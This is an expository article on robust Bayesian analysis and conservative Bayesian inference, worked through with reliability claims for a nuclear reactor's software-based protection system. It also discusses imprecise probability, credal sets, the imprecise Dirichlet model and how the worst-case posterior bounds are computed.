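# Robust Bayesian analysis and conservative Bayesian inference: the gap between bounds and the worst acceptable value

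## Two questions asked of one set of priors

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, called the prior, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with data. Robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs", examines how much the result changes when the inputs vary within stated limits. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a newer method that software reliability researchers developed for safety-critical systems. It finds the least favourable result consistent with an assessor's partly stated beliefs, to check whether a claim about the system still holds. Both methods replace the single prior with a set of priors and look at the extreme results, but they use those extremes differently.

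### One prior and one test

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that must shut it down safely whenever sensor readings require it. Each such occasion is called a demand, and the system's reliability is measured by its unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on the next demand. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility that volunteered to show its regulator statistically that a reactor's software-based protection system had a pfd no worse than 0.001. The target was fairly modest because the plant had other defences, notably a simple secondary system without software. The utility had a simulator that could produce demands like those in real operation, and planned to run 5,000 of them without a failure.

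A Bayesian analysis of such a test starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd that represents how plausible each value was before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the test result for each possible value. If the pfd is p and the demands are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 for a very reliable system and, once n is large, close to 0 for an unreliable one. The assessor multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total is 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution the assessor should hold after the test.

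Littlewood and Wright had no information from which to build a prior, so they used the uniform one, which spreads probability evenly over every value from 0 to 1. After n demands without failure the posterior density is then (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the posterior probability that the pfd is at most 0.001 works out as

1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹.

After 1,000 successes, the posterior probability of the claim is about 63%. The utility's acceptance threshold, the posterior probability the claim must reach before the assessor accepts it, was 99%. Reaching it takes at least 4,602 successes. A classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 4,603.

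The uniform prior represents a definite opinion, even though such close agreement can make it look harmless. Before the test, it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the pfd being at most 0.001, and a probability of one half to the system failing on more than half of demands. An engineer who has reviewed the design and the development records would be unlikely to start with that opinion, but an engineer who wants to use a different prior has to specify it and defend the choice to a regulator.

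### When the evidence does not fix a prior

A full prior assigns a probability to each of the infinitely many ranges of pfd values. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) say it is often impractical to ask an assessor for beliefs about all of these ranges. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) say it is hard to obtain even one or two points of the distribution from an expert, such as the expert's confidence that the pfd lies below a given value.

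Their example is the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The software-based protection system was originally required to have a pfd no worse than 0.0001. Nuclear industry experts had evidence from the production process, testing and static analysis of the program (examination of the code without running it), but they could not agree that it justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the wider safety case then showed that 0.001 would be sufficient. If well-informed experts cannot agree on how confident to be in a single bound, they are unlikely to agree on a full prior distribution.

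Even when experts introspect well, the evidence may be too thin to single out one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a global temperature forecast. If 0.75 seems a reasonable degree of belief, it is hard to say what would be wrong with 0.75001. This arbitrary choice can matter in a safety assessment. Salako and Zhao warn that a prior that misrepresents the assessor's beliefs can make the result needlessly pessimistic or dangerously optimistic.

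The alternative is to state only what the evidence supports and to keep every prior that agrees with it. These priors together form the set of priors. Suppose that an assessor is willing to assert one thing about the reactor system: there is a 50% probability that its pfd is at most 0.0001. Salako and Zhao call a figure like 0.0001 an engineering goal, a target that the developers aim for and that is usually much stricter than the bound the claim needs. The set then contains smooth priors, lumpy priors and priors that put all their weight on two values, provided that each gives probability one half to the range from 0 to 0.0001. The assessor applies Bayes' theorem to each of them separately. The smallest and largest answers that come out are the lower and upper posterior values, and the upper minus the lower is the gap. (Where the set has no member that attains an extreme exactly, the value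 that its members approach takes its place.)

The two values are easy to find in this case. Let the system pass 4,602 demands, and let the claim again be that the pfd is at most 0.001. To make the posterior probability of the claim as low as possible, put each half of the prior where it does most damage. The half that must lie at or below 0.0001 goes exactly at 0.0001, the value in that range that gives the least credit for a run without failures. The other half goes just above 0.001, where the claim is false but a clean run is still as likely as a false claim allows. Bayes' theorem then gives

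(0.5 × 0.9999⁴⁶⁰²) / (0.5 × 0.9999⁴⁶⁰² + 0.5 × 0.999⁴⁶⁰²) ≈ 0.984.

The upper value comes from moving the second half of the prior down to somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.001. Every value that this prior allows satisfies the claim, so the posterior probability is 1. Before the test, the lower and upper values were 0.5 and 1, so the test has shrunk the gap from 0.5 to about 0.016.

### The two questions

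Robust Bayesian analysis measures the gap between the lower and upper posterior values, while conservative Bayesian inference checks whether the worse of the two meets the acceptance threshold. For the reactor system above, the gap is 0.016, and the worse value does not meet the threshold.

A statistician interested in sensitivity might be content with that gap, because the posterior probability is at least 98.4% whichever prior in the set is right. A regulator who has asked for 99% cannot accept the claim yet. By the same formula, 5,103 demands without failure would raise the lower value to 99%. Stronger prior evidence would also help. If the assessor had been able to justify 90% confidence in the engineering goal instead of 50%, the lower value after 4,602 demands would have been 99.8%, and 2,663 demands would have been enough to reach 99%. The uniform prior requires 4,602, so taking the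 worst value over a set can be less strict than using one conventional prior. It is guaranteed to be at least as strict only when the set contains the conventional prior. This set does not contain the uniform prior, which gives the engineering goal a probability of 0.0001.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) draw much the same distinction in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They describe robust methods as evaluating how sensitive the outputs of an inference are to changes in its inputs, or to ignorance about them. The gap between the bounds measures this sensitivity, and a small enough gap could mean that the analyst can tolerate some ignorance about the prior or the likelihood. They use conservatism to mean erring on the side of caution by checking whether even the worst possible posterior value is acceptable. They add that this amounts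 to a special case of conditional gamma-maximin, a known decision rule, with accepting and rejecting as the only actions.

Salako and Muhammad also show how much more testing a conservative analysis can require when the set does include the uniform prior. They consider a claim about future operation rather than a bound on the pfd. Littlewood and Wright had given a good reason to prefer such claims. With 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, the remaining 1% could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1, so the bound does not determine how likely the system is to get through a year. Salako and Muhammad therefore ask how much testing would support a probability of about 0.99 that the system handles the next 46 demands correctly. With the uniform prior, the answer is again 4,602 demands without failure. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶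 and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the answer is 46,861.

The system and the test are the same for both figures. The uniform prior requires some 42,000 fewer demands because it also specifies how probability is spread inside each of the three intervals, a detail for which the assessor may have no evidence. Conservatism does not always raise the requirement tenfold, though. The set of priors here is very loose, with 99.99% of the prior probability allowed to lie anywhere above 10⁻⁴, and moving the upper dividing point to 2 × 10⁻⁵ changes the requirement to 39,294.

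Work on robustness usually has no such pass mark. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, takes up a textbook case in which a child scores 115 on an intelligence test with a standard error of 10 points. The prior for the child's true score is a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Sivaganesan lets up to a tenth of that prior be wrong, within some limits on its shape, and finds that the posterior probability of a true score above 100 stays between 0.89 and 0.91. The answer therefore hardly depends on the doubtful part of the prior. The calculation does not address whether 0.89 is high enough for some purpose, such as a place in a special class.

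Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, interprets the two bounds in the same way. The analyst can state a prediction confidently if the bounds are close together for all reasonable choices of the set of priors. If they are far apart, reasonable priors lead to quite different predictions.

The two approaches share most of their mathematics. In both, the quantity of interest is a ratio of two averages over the prior. The denominator is the average of the likelihood, and the numerator is the average of the likelihood multiplied by whatever the analyst wants to know, such as the chance of surviving the next 46 demands. The task is to find how low or how high this ratio can go as the prior ranges over its set. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the robust Bayesian literature had already studied more general versions of their problem.

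One of Lavine's calculations could serve either purpose. It starts from a uniform prior for repeated trials with two possible outcomes, and it fits a protection system that has passed ten demands. Under the uniform prior, the chance of failure on the next demand is a little under 0.09. If the prior density can be anything from half to twice the uniform density, the chance can be as high as 0.13, and if the range is a tenth to ten times, as high as 0.24. Lavine computed these figures to show how much the prior matters. A safety assessor willing to assert the wider limits on the prior could take 0.24 as the worst case and compare it with the highest failure probability the plant can tolerate.

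A conservative assessor needs only the worse bound, which is the lower one when the posterior quantity is confidence in a claim and the upper one when it is a probability of failure. Both bounds matter equally in a sensitivity analysis, because the analyst wants to know how much the answer depends on the choice of prior, whichever way it moves.

### Where the two approaches came from

The idea of a set of priors is older than either of these uses. Sivaganesan credits it to the statistician I. J. Good, who thought prior information is usually too vague to express as a single distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Good held that in principle most subjective probabilities can only be placed within some interval, though it is often convenient to forget this and work with precise estimates. In 1973 Peter Huber worked out the range of a posterior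 probability when an arbitrary distribution contaminates part of the prior. James Berger's 1984 essay on the robust Bayesian viewpoint revived Good's idea and laid the foundation for later work on sensitivity. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) developed Huber's kind of set as a model of the error an analyst thinks possible in a stated prior. The philosopher Isaac Levi, from the 1970s, and Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, instead treated sets of probabilities as a representation of belief. Walley's book did much to establish the name "imprecise probability" for such theories. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, compared imprecise probability with Bayesian robustness and judged that they use similar calculations for different problems.

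CBI grew out of safety engineering. Bishop and colleagues had noticed an informal argument in the Sizewell B discussions that, if we are fairly confident the pfd is better than 0.0001, claiming only 0.001 is cautious enough for us to treat that figure as true. In a 2011 paper, they asked whether such reasoning is ever justified. They considered an expert who states a single belief about the pfd, and looked for the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief. They found that the resulting figures become useful only once the system has also run for a while without failing.

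## What a set of probabilities can stand for

A single stated belief about a system's probability of failure on demand is consistent with many priors, and the analyst has to decide what this set of priors represents. On the sensitivity reading, one prior in the set is correct, but the analyst has not identified it. On the indeterminate-belief reading, no single prior is correct. The expert believes only what all the priors in the set agree on, so the set itself is the expert's state of belief.

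A model that philosophers often attribute to I. J. Good fits the sensitivity reading. It places a precise probability function in a "black box" that the believer cannot open, and only rough judgements come out, such as "X is more likely than Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's historical appendix says Good may have intended the precise function only as an aid to calculation. Isaac Levi was more interested in people who see their own opinions clearly and still have no precise probability to report. Levi wrote that they may refuse to give one because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant it. Walley likewise distinguished a correct but unknown probability from an indeterminate one.

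The two readings can lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour. In an example due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Under a single prior, the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Katie Steele's comment that only genuinely indeterminate belief can make this pattern rational. If the person had a correct prior but did not know which it was, some prior in the set would have to support both choices, and none does.

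Levi called the set a credal set and derived it from the sentences a person takes as certain and a standing commitment about which probabilities those sentences support. In the reactor test, one of those sentences would be that the demands are independent. Levi also required a credal set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. He argued that a person torn between two distributions should keep their averages too, because each average could resolve the conflict.

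An awkward consequence of this requirement is that averaging two distributions can lose a judgement they share. Suppose that one distribution gives each of two valves a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both treat the valves as independent. Their equal average gives each valve a 1/2 chance of failing, so independence would require a 1/4 chance that both fail. The average gives 5/18 instead, so it does not treat the valves as independent.

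### Buying and selling prices

Walley's theory starts from gambles, which are payoffs that depend on something uncertain. A gamble's lower prevision is the highest price a person is willing to pay for it, and its upper prevision is the lowest price at which they are willing to sell it.

Suppose a ticket pays £100 if a new pump fails its first test, and nothing otherwise. An engineer will buy the ticket for up to £10 and sell it for £30 or more. At prices in between, the engineer prefers not to trade. The lower and upper previsions are £10 and £30, which correspond to lower and upper probabilities of failure of 0.1 and 0.3 if the stakes are small enough for the engineer to value every pound equally. Bruno de Finetti's older theory of betting assumes that anyone unwilling to buy at some price is willing to sell at it, so the two prices meet at a single fair price. C. A. B. Smith questioned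 this assumption in 1961, and Walley built on Smith's work.

Coherence is the requirement that a person's prices fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives three conditions for buying prices:

- The price of a gamble is at least its smallest possible payoff.
- Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the price by the same number.
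- The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.

Being willing to sell the failure ticket for £30 is the same as being willing to pay £70 for a ticket that pays £100 if the pump passes. If the engineer would also pay £40 for the failure ticket, someone could sell the engineer both tickets for £110. Together they pay £100, so the engineer loses £10 whether or not the pump passes. Prices can also be incoherent without exposing the engineer to a certain loss. An engineer might pay £10 for a ticket on a leak and £20 for a ticket on a seizure, but at most £25 for a ticket that pays if either happens. If the pump cannot do both, this is inconsistent, because the engineer would already pay £30 for the same payoff by buying the two tickets separately.

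By the envelope theorem, buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected payoffs over some set of ordinary probability distributions. For the pump, the set could contain every probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.3, or only 0.1 and 0.3, since different sets can produce the same prices. Coherence ensures only that the engineer's prices are consistent with each other, so 0.1 may still not be a sensible figure for this pump.

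The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that someone may refuse all but very favourable bets for reasons that have little to do with belief, so a wide gap between the two prices may show only caution. A single price would at least depend on the person's opinion. Mark Kaplan answers that a person who names 0.8 because the rules require a number may have no reason to choose 0.8. The dispute is less pressing on the sensitivity reading, because the engineer has a fair price somewhere between the two quoted prices of £10 and £30.

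### Updating every member

Under both readings, learning from data means updating each member of the set separately, as in the reactor example, and dropping any member that assigned the data zero probability.

The bounds sometimes have a simple formula. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a result of Wasserman's for sets of priors that fix the probability of certain ranges but not how it is spread within each range. The lower posterior probability of a claim is then a/(a + b), where a is the smallest average likelihood that a prior in the set can give to the values where the claim is true, and b is the largest that a prior in the set can give to the values where it is false. For the reactor assessor who was 50% confident in the engineering goal, the formula reproduces the lower value of 0.984.

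Other sets are easy to handle because they have only a few vertices, which are members that are not averages of other members. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) call a credal set finitely generated if it is convex and has finitely many vertices, or extreme elements. For example, all weighted averages of two given priors form such a set, and the two priors are its vertices. The analyst needs to update only those two priors, even though the set has infinitely many members.

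To see why, suppose that two experts assess a system that then passes ten demands. One has a uniform prior for the pfd, and the other is more optimistic, with a prior density of 10(1 − p)⁹. After the test, their chances of failure on the next demand are 1/12, or 0.083, and 1/21, or 0.048. Now take a prior that gives weights w₁ and w₂ to the experts' priors. If m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the two priors gave to the test result, and v₁ and v₂ are the two updated answers, the mixed prior leads to

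(w₁m₁v₁ + w₂m₂v₂) / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂).

This is a weighted average of v₁ and v₂, so it always lies between them, however far the data shift the weights. Ten successes had probability 1/11 under the uniform prior and 1/2 under the optimistic prior, so equal weights before the test become about 15% and 85% after it, and the mixed answer is 0.053.

The same reasoning works for any number of vertices. Cozman (2013) uses it in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* to find the highest and lowest posterior probabilities by checking only the vertices. It also applies to posterior averages, but not to posterior variances, because a mixture can have a larger variance than either of its parts. For the quantities it covers, adding Levi's averages to a set changes neither the gap nor the worst value, so the dispute over convexity matters much less in practice.

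### Ignorance and learning

If a set of priors should reflect only the evidence, an analyst with no evidence should apparently keep every prior. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) endorses Walley's argument for this, which uses two principles. The symmetry principle is that an ignorant person has no reason to favour one outcome over another. The embedding principle is that the probability of an event should not depend on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Uniform probabilities violate the embedding principle because they make the chance of failure 1/2 if the listed outcomes are "pass" and "fail", but 2/3 if the analyst lists safe and dangerous failures separately. Walley proved that both principles hold only for the vacuous model, which gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible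 a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

An analyst who starts from the vacuous model can never learn anything, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose that the reactor system's pfd is either 0.0001 or 0.001. A run of 4,602 successes is about 63 times as likely if the pfd is 0.0001, so it multiplies the odds on that value by 63. A prior probability of 0.5 for that value rises to 0.984, but one of about 0.016 rises only to 0.5, and one of 0.00016 only to 0.01. The vacuous set contains all of these priors and smaller ones, so after the test its members still cover every value between 0 and 1. A longer run would not help, because the set always contains a prior low enough to cancel it.

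Walley accepted the result and proposed near-ignorance models instead. These are vacuous about some quantities, such as the outcome of the next demand, but not about every function of the unknown chance. The best known is the imprecise Dirichlet model. For two outcomes, it contains every prior whose density is proportional to

pˢᵗ⁻¹ (1 − p)ˢ⁽¹⁻ᵗ⁾⁻¹,

where p is the chance of failure. The number t is the failure chance that the prior expects, and it can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. The number s is the same for all members and sets how strongly each one resists the data. After k failures in n trials, the chance of failure on the next trial is (k + st)/(n + s), as if the analyst had already seen s trials with a fraction t of failures. Letting t approach 0 and then 1 gives the bounds

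k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

Before any trials, the bounds on the chance of failure are 0 and 1. With s = 2, the chance of failure lies between 0 and 2/12, or about 0.17, after ten successes in a row, and between 0 and 2/4,604, or about 0.00043, after 4,602. The lower bound stays at 0 until a failure occurs, because the set contains priors with an expected chance of failure close to 0. In Walley's example, which Lee works through in software, one red marble in six draws gives bounds of 0.125 and 0.375 for the next draw being red. The gap between the bounds is s/(n + s), whatever the number of failures or red marbles.

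These bounds narrow because every prior in the set counts for only s trials, so a long enough test outweighs all of them. The vacuous set does not limit how many trials a prior can count for. Fixing s is a substantive assumption that affects probabilities even before the test. With s = 2, the probability that the next two demands bring a failure and then a success is at most 1/6, while complete ignorance about p would allow up to 1/4.

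Walley suggested choosing s between 1 and 2, which can be too low for safety work. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) considered a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two and none involved three. With s = 2, these data lowered the upper expectation for the share of three-component failures from 0.015 to below 0.001, and they concluded that the model updates too fast when a count is zero. They suggest that the analyst ask how many single-component failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, and use that number as the largest value of s. Their own answer was 10. By the same test, using s = 2 for the reactor system means being prepared to cut the upper chance of failure from 1 to 1/2 after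 two successful demands. With s = 10, the upper chance after 4,602 successes is 0.0022, five times as high as with s = 2.

Piatti and colleagues found a more serious problem. If a medical test sometimes gives the wrong result, an analyst using the imprecise Dirichlet model learns nothing about the share of people who are ill, however many results come in and however rare the errors are. For a protection system, the counterpart is a monitor that occasionally records a failure as a success. Some priors in the set put nearly all their weight on failure chances close to 1. If the monitor is perfect, a single success rules out a failure chance of exactly 1 and shifts the weight of these priors towards lower values. If the monitor can err, 4,602 recorded successes in a row have a tiny but positive probability even when the system always fails. The most extreme priors put enough weight near 1 to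 outweigh that tiny probability, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

With a single prior, an error rate of one in a million would make almost no difference. Piatti and colleagues conclude that analysts should look for models of weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance. For example, the bounds would narrow again if an assessor ruled out priors whose expected chance of failure is above one half. The reactor assessor who is 50% confident in the engineering goal also avoids the problem, because this belief excludes priors that put nearly all their weight on high chances of failure.

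Excluding priors in this way is harder to defend for someone who holds that belief should reflect only the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma it credits to Roger White and Aron Vallinder. A person with no evidence who keeps every prior cannot learn, and one who drops the extreme priors seems to go beyond the evidence. Susanna Rinard replies that a vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is an updating rule that discards priors that gave the observed data an extremely small probability, but nobody has yet worked it out in full. Inertia is less puzzling on the sensitivity reading, because an analyst who has ruled out no candidate for the correct prior cannot tell how far the data should move that prior.

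### Which reading each question needs

The question about the gap fits the sensitivity reading most naturally. If one prior is correct, the gap is the largest difference between the answers that two candidate priors can give. When the gap is small, questioning the expert further is not worth the effort. Troffaes and colleagues describe their calculation as a sensitivity analysis "in the sense of robust Bayes".

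On the indeterminate-belief reading, the gap measures how unsettled the opinion is. Walley tentatively treated it as a measure of how little evidence there is as well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Two equally reliable witnesses disagree about a coin, one reporting a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. There is more evidence than before they spoke, yet a wide gap may be the right response to it.

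The worst-case question fits the indeterminate-belief reading well. Under that reading, the lower posterior probability is the highest price, in pounds, that the assessor would pay for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true. A regulator who requires 99% confidence therefore needs an assessor who would pay 99p, but the reactor assessor, whose lower value is 0.984, would pay at most 98.4p. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Hutter, 2009) reports that Walley recommended a similar check for that model, namely whether the smallest posterior probability of a hypothesis reaches a set level. With s = 2 and 4,602 successes, the smallest posterior probability that the pfd is at most 0.001 is about 94.4%. Reaching 99% would take roughly 6,600 successes.

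Each question suits one reading of the set best, but can be asked under either. If the set contains one correct prior, the posterior value from that prior is at least as good as the worst value across the set, so a regulator can rely on the worst case without taking a view on indeterminate belief. Conservative Bayesian inference can be read this way too, because an assessor may believe more than the few things that are practical to ask about. A follower of Levi, who accepts indeterminate belief, can still calculate the gap between the bounds.

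The readings differ more over what to do when a claim falls short. On the sensitivity reading, the assessor with a lower value of 0.984 could think harder about the system and might find grounds to exclude the worst-case prior without further testing. If the set already expresses everything the assessor believes, only new evidence can raise the lower value.

### The case for a single prior

Some philosophers and statisticians think neither reading is needed, because a single prior can already distinguish weak evidence from strong evidence. Suppose someone has seen one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and has never seen a second coin tossed. She may put the chance of heads at 0.5 for both, but a single toss of the second coin will change her opinion of that coin much more than a single toss of the first would change her opinion of the first. The usual reply is that this difference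 gives her no reason to prefer betting on the first coin, a preference many people find sensible.

A related argument is that the kind of uncertainty does not matter once someone has to act. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) report this as a common Bayesian position and answer that people can often refuse or delay a decision, or act to reduce the uncertainty first. A regulator usually can, since it can ask for more tests.

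Adam Elga argues that people with imprecise beliefs can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets in turn, one that loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, then one with the outcomes swapped. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −£10 to £15, so refusing it seems reasonable, but accepting both guarantees £5. Elga first claimed that no decision rule for imprecise beliefs could forbid refusing both, but has since acknowledged that some rules do. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that merely permit refusing both.

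The indeterminate-belief reading also has a problem with measuring accuracy. Forecasters with single probabilities can use a strictly proper scoring rule, under which they expect the best score only if they report what they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no rule giving a single number can do this for imprecise forecasts, and work on weaker substitutes continues. An analyst using the sensitivity reading can score each candidate prior separately. Bradley nevertheless argues that some imprecise models do better overall than single probabilities when judged by coherence, the ability to learn, and insensitivity to how the problem is presented.

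The most practical alternative is a hierarchical prior, in which the analyst weights each prior in the set by how plausible it seems and averages them into one. Williamson asks why anyone should stop at sets. If a single probability is too precise, so is a set with precise boundaries, and the same reasoning leads to sets of sets. Williamson prefers to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies on pragmatic grounds that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires, so the moon has to be included when calculating the tides but can be left out when aiming a cannon.

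In the reactor system, the weights on the priors can decide whether the claim passes. The worst-case prior puts half its probability at 0.0001 and half just above 0.001, while a milder prior puts the second half at 0.0005. With equal weights on the two priors, 4,602 successes give a 99.3% probability that the pfd is at most 0.001, and the claim passes the 99% threshold. With 90% of the weight on the worst-case prior, the probability is 98.6% and the claim fails. The result changes from pass to fail when that weight reaches about two-thirds. An assessor who has evidence about how plausible the two priors are should use it, and the hierarchical prior is a good way to do so. Without such evidence, the assessor has the same problem that led to using a set of priors, which is having to choose a number that the evidence does not support and letting it decide whether the system is safe enough.

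## Choosing the set of priors and computing its bounds

The analyst still needs judgement to choose the set of priors. A larger set is easier to defend, but it includes stranger priors, and its bounds may be too far apart to be useful. Pericchi lists four properties that James Berger looked for in a set: it should be easy to elicit from an expert and to interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to cover the real uncertainty, and usable in problems with several unknowns. Ruggeri, in *Bayesian Robustness*, adds that it should leave out unreasonable priors. Each common choice falls short on at least one of these properties.

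The reactor test shows how much the choice can matter. Unless stated otherwise, the system in the examples below has passed 4,602 demands without failure, and the claim is that its pfd is at most 0.001. The uniform prior gives this claim a posterior probability of 0.990.

### Priors from one family

A parametric class contains the distributions from one family whose parameters lie in a range supplied by the expert, for example as limits on the prior's mean and spread. The bounds are usually easy to compute, since the analyst only varies one or two numbers and recalculates the posterior.

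The main weakness of such a class is that its priors can be too alike. The two experts in the earlier ten-demand example had prior densities of the form b(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, one with b = 1 and one with b = 10. If b can take any value between these, the posterior probability of the claim ranges only from 0.9900 to 0.9901. All these priors are smooth, and none has a peak away from 0. An assessor who suspects a particular design flaw might think a pfd slightly above 0.001 quite likely, but no prior in the class represents that opinion.

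A family can also fix the tails of the prior, about which experts rarely have firm views. Ruggeri repeats an example from Berger's 1985 textbook, in which an expert believes that an unknown quantity is equally likely to be positive or negative and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. The expert also expects a symmetric prior with a single peak. Both a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, fit this description. After a measurement of 1 with a standard error of 1, the posterior means are 0.69 for the normal prior and 0.52 for the Cauchy. After a measurement of 10, they are 6.87 and 9.80. An analyst who considered only normal priors would miss this disagreement.

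### Stated probabilities and averages

A quantile class contains every prior that gives stated probabilities to stated intervals. The assessor who is 50% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001 has defined such a class, whose lower posterior value for the claim is 0.984. Ruggeri suggests taking the probabilities from records of earlier systems, or asking the expert to split the range of possible values into parts that seem equally likely. The expert can also give a range for each probability. If the assessor says only that the confidence is between 40% and 60%, the lower value falls to 0.977.

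Experts find this kind of question natural, but Pericchi warns that the resulting class "allows very wild priors", such as those that put all of an interval's probability on a single value.

Moment classes fix averages instead of probabilities. The simplest condition is on the prior mean of the pfd, which is the chance that the first demand fails. Ruggeri recommends asking experts about observable events like this one. For a system that engineers repair after each failure, an expert can give limits on the chance that the first failure comes after one month, six months and so on. Each answer becomes a condition on an average over the prior.

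Suppose that an expert puts the chance of failure on the first demand at one in 10,000. At most a tenth of the prior can then lie above 0.001, because otherwise the mean would exceed the expert's figure. The worst prior for the claim puts a tenth of its probability just above 0.001 and the rest at exactly 0, and the lower posterior value is 0.9989. This is a strong result from a single number, but that number is hard to justify. A 1% chance that the pfd is 0.5 would by itself add 0.005 to the mean, which is 50 times the expert's figure. The worst prior is also implausible, since it gives the system a 90% chance of being perfect.

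### Why a few points are enough

In both of these classes, the lower value comes from a prior that puts all its probability on two points, even though the classes contain infinitely many smooth priors. To explain why, we use x for a possible value of the pfd, L(x) for the likelihood, and h(x) for the quantity the analyst wants to know at x. For the claim about the pfd, h(x) is 1 if x is at most 0.001 and 0 otherwise. For the chance of handling the next 46 demands, h(x) is (1 − x)⁴⁶. The ratio of averages described earlier is then the prior average of h(x)L(x) divided by the prior average of L(x).

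Suppose that the assessor has given probabilities w₁, …, wₙ to n intervals. In Proposition 1 of their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad prove that, for any prior that agrees with these probabilities, there is one point xᵢ in each interval for which

(w₁h(x₁)L(x₁) + … + wₙh(xₙ)L(xₙ)) / (w₁L(x₁) + … + wₙL(xₙ))

equals the posterior value from that prior. Every value that the class can produce therefore also comes from a prior with n points, and the analyst can look for the extremes among those.

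The proof is by contradiction. Let R be the posterior value from some prior in the class, and suppose that no choice of points reproduces it. The ratio above changes continuously as the points move within their intervals, so it can never jump across R. It must be below R for every choice of points, or above R for every choice. Take the case where it is always below. Then

w₁h(x₁)L(x₁) + … + wₙh(xₙ)L(xₙ) < R × (w₁L(x₁) + … + wₙL(xₙ))

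whatever the points are. Now draw each point at random from the original prior, restricted to that point's interval, and average both sides. The left side becomes the prior average of h(x)L(x), and the right side becomes R times the prior average of L(x). The left side must still be smaller, but R is by definition the number that makes the two sides equal. The same argument works with the inequality reversed.

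This proof requires h to be continuous, so it does not cover the claim that the pfd is at most 0.001, for which h jumps from 1 to 0. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, prove a version that drops this requirement and also allows moment conditions. If the assessor states n interval probabilities and q averages, then for every prior in the class there is another with at most n + q points whose posterior value is at least as low. The expert in the example above stated one average, and the only interval was the whole range with probability 1, so two points were enough.

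Before either paper, Moreno and Cano proved a form of this idea in 1991 for priors with fixed probabilities on a finite collection of sets, and Betrò, Ruggeri and Męczarski proved one in 1994 for general moment conditions. The 2026 paper extends the idea to overlapping ranges, which can arise when two experts comment on different parts of the scale. The analyst cuts the ranges into non-overlapping pieces and also lets the division of probability among the pieces vary. With n stated ranges, an extreme prior needs at most n + 1 of the pieces.

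The assessor does not have to believe in these few-point priors. Salako and Muhammad describe them as cautious interpretations of the evidence, while the stated constraints represent what the assessor believes. If the assessor can divide the range ever more finely, the worst posterior value approaches the value given by a fully specified prior.

### Finding the points

The remaining step is to find where in each interval the point should go. Suppose the assessor who is 50% confident in the engineering goal of 0.0001 wants to know how low the posterior probability of handling the next 46 demands can be. Moving the half of the prior probability above 0.0001 to a higher pfd makes future failures more likely, but it also makes the 4,602 successes less likely, so that half has less weight after the test. The posterior probability is lowest at the pfd where these two effects balance.

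A method that Dinkelbach published in 1967 finds it by removing the division. The analyst begins with a guess, φ, for the lowest posterior value. A prior gives a value below φ exactly when its average of

h(x)L(x) − φL(x)

is negative. Because this expression is a simple average over the prior, each interval contributes to it separately. The analyst can therefore put each interval's probability wherever the expression is smallest, without considering the other intervals. The posterior value from the resulting prior becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops falling.

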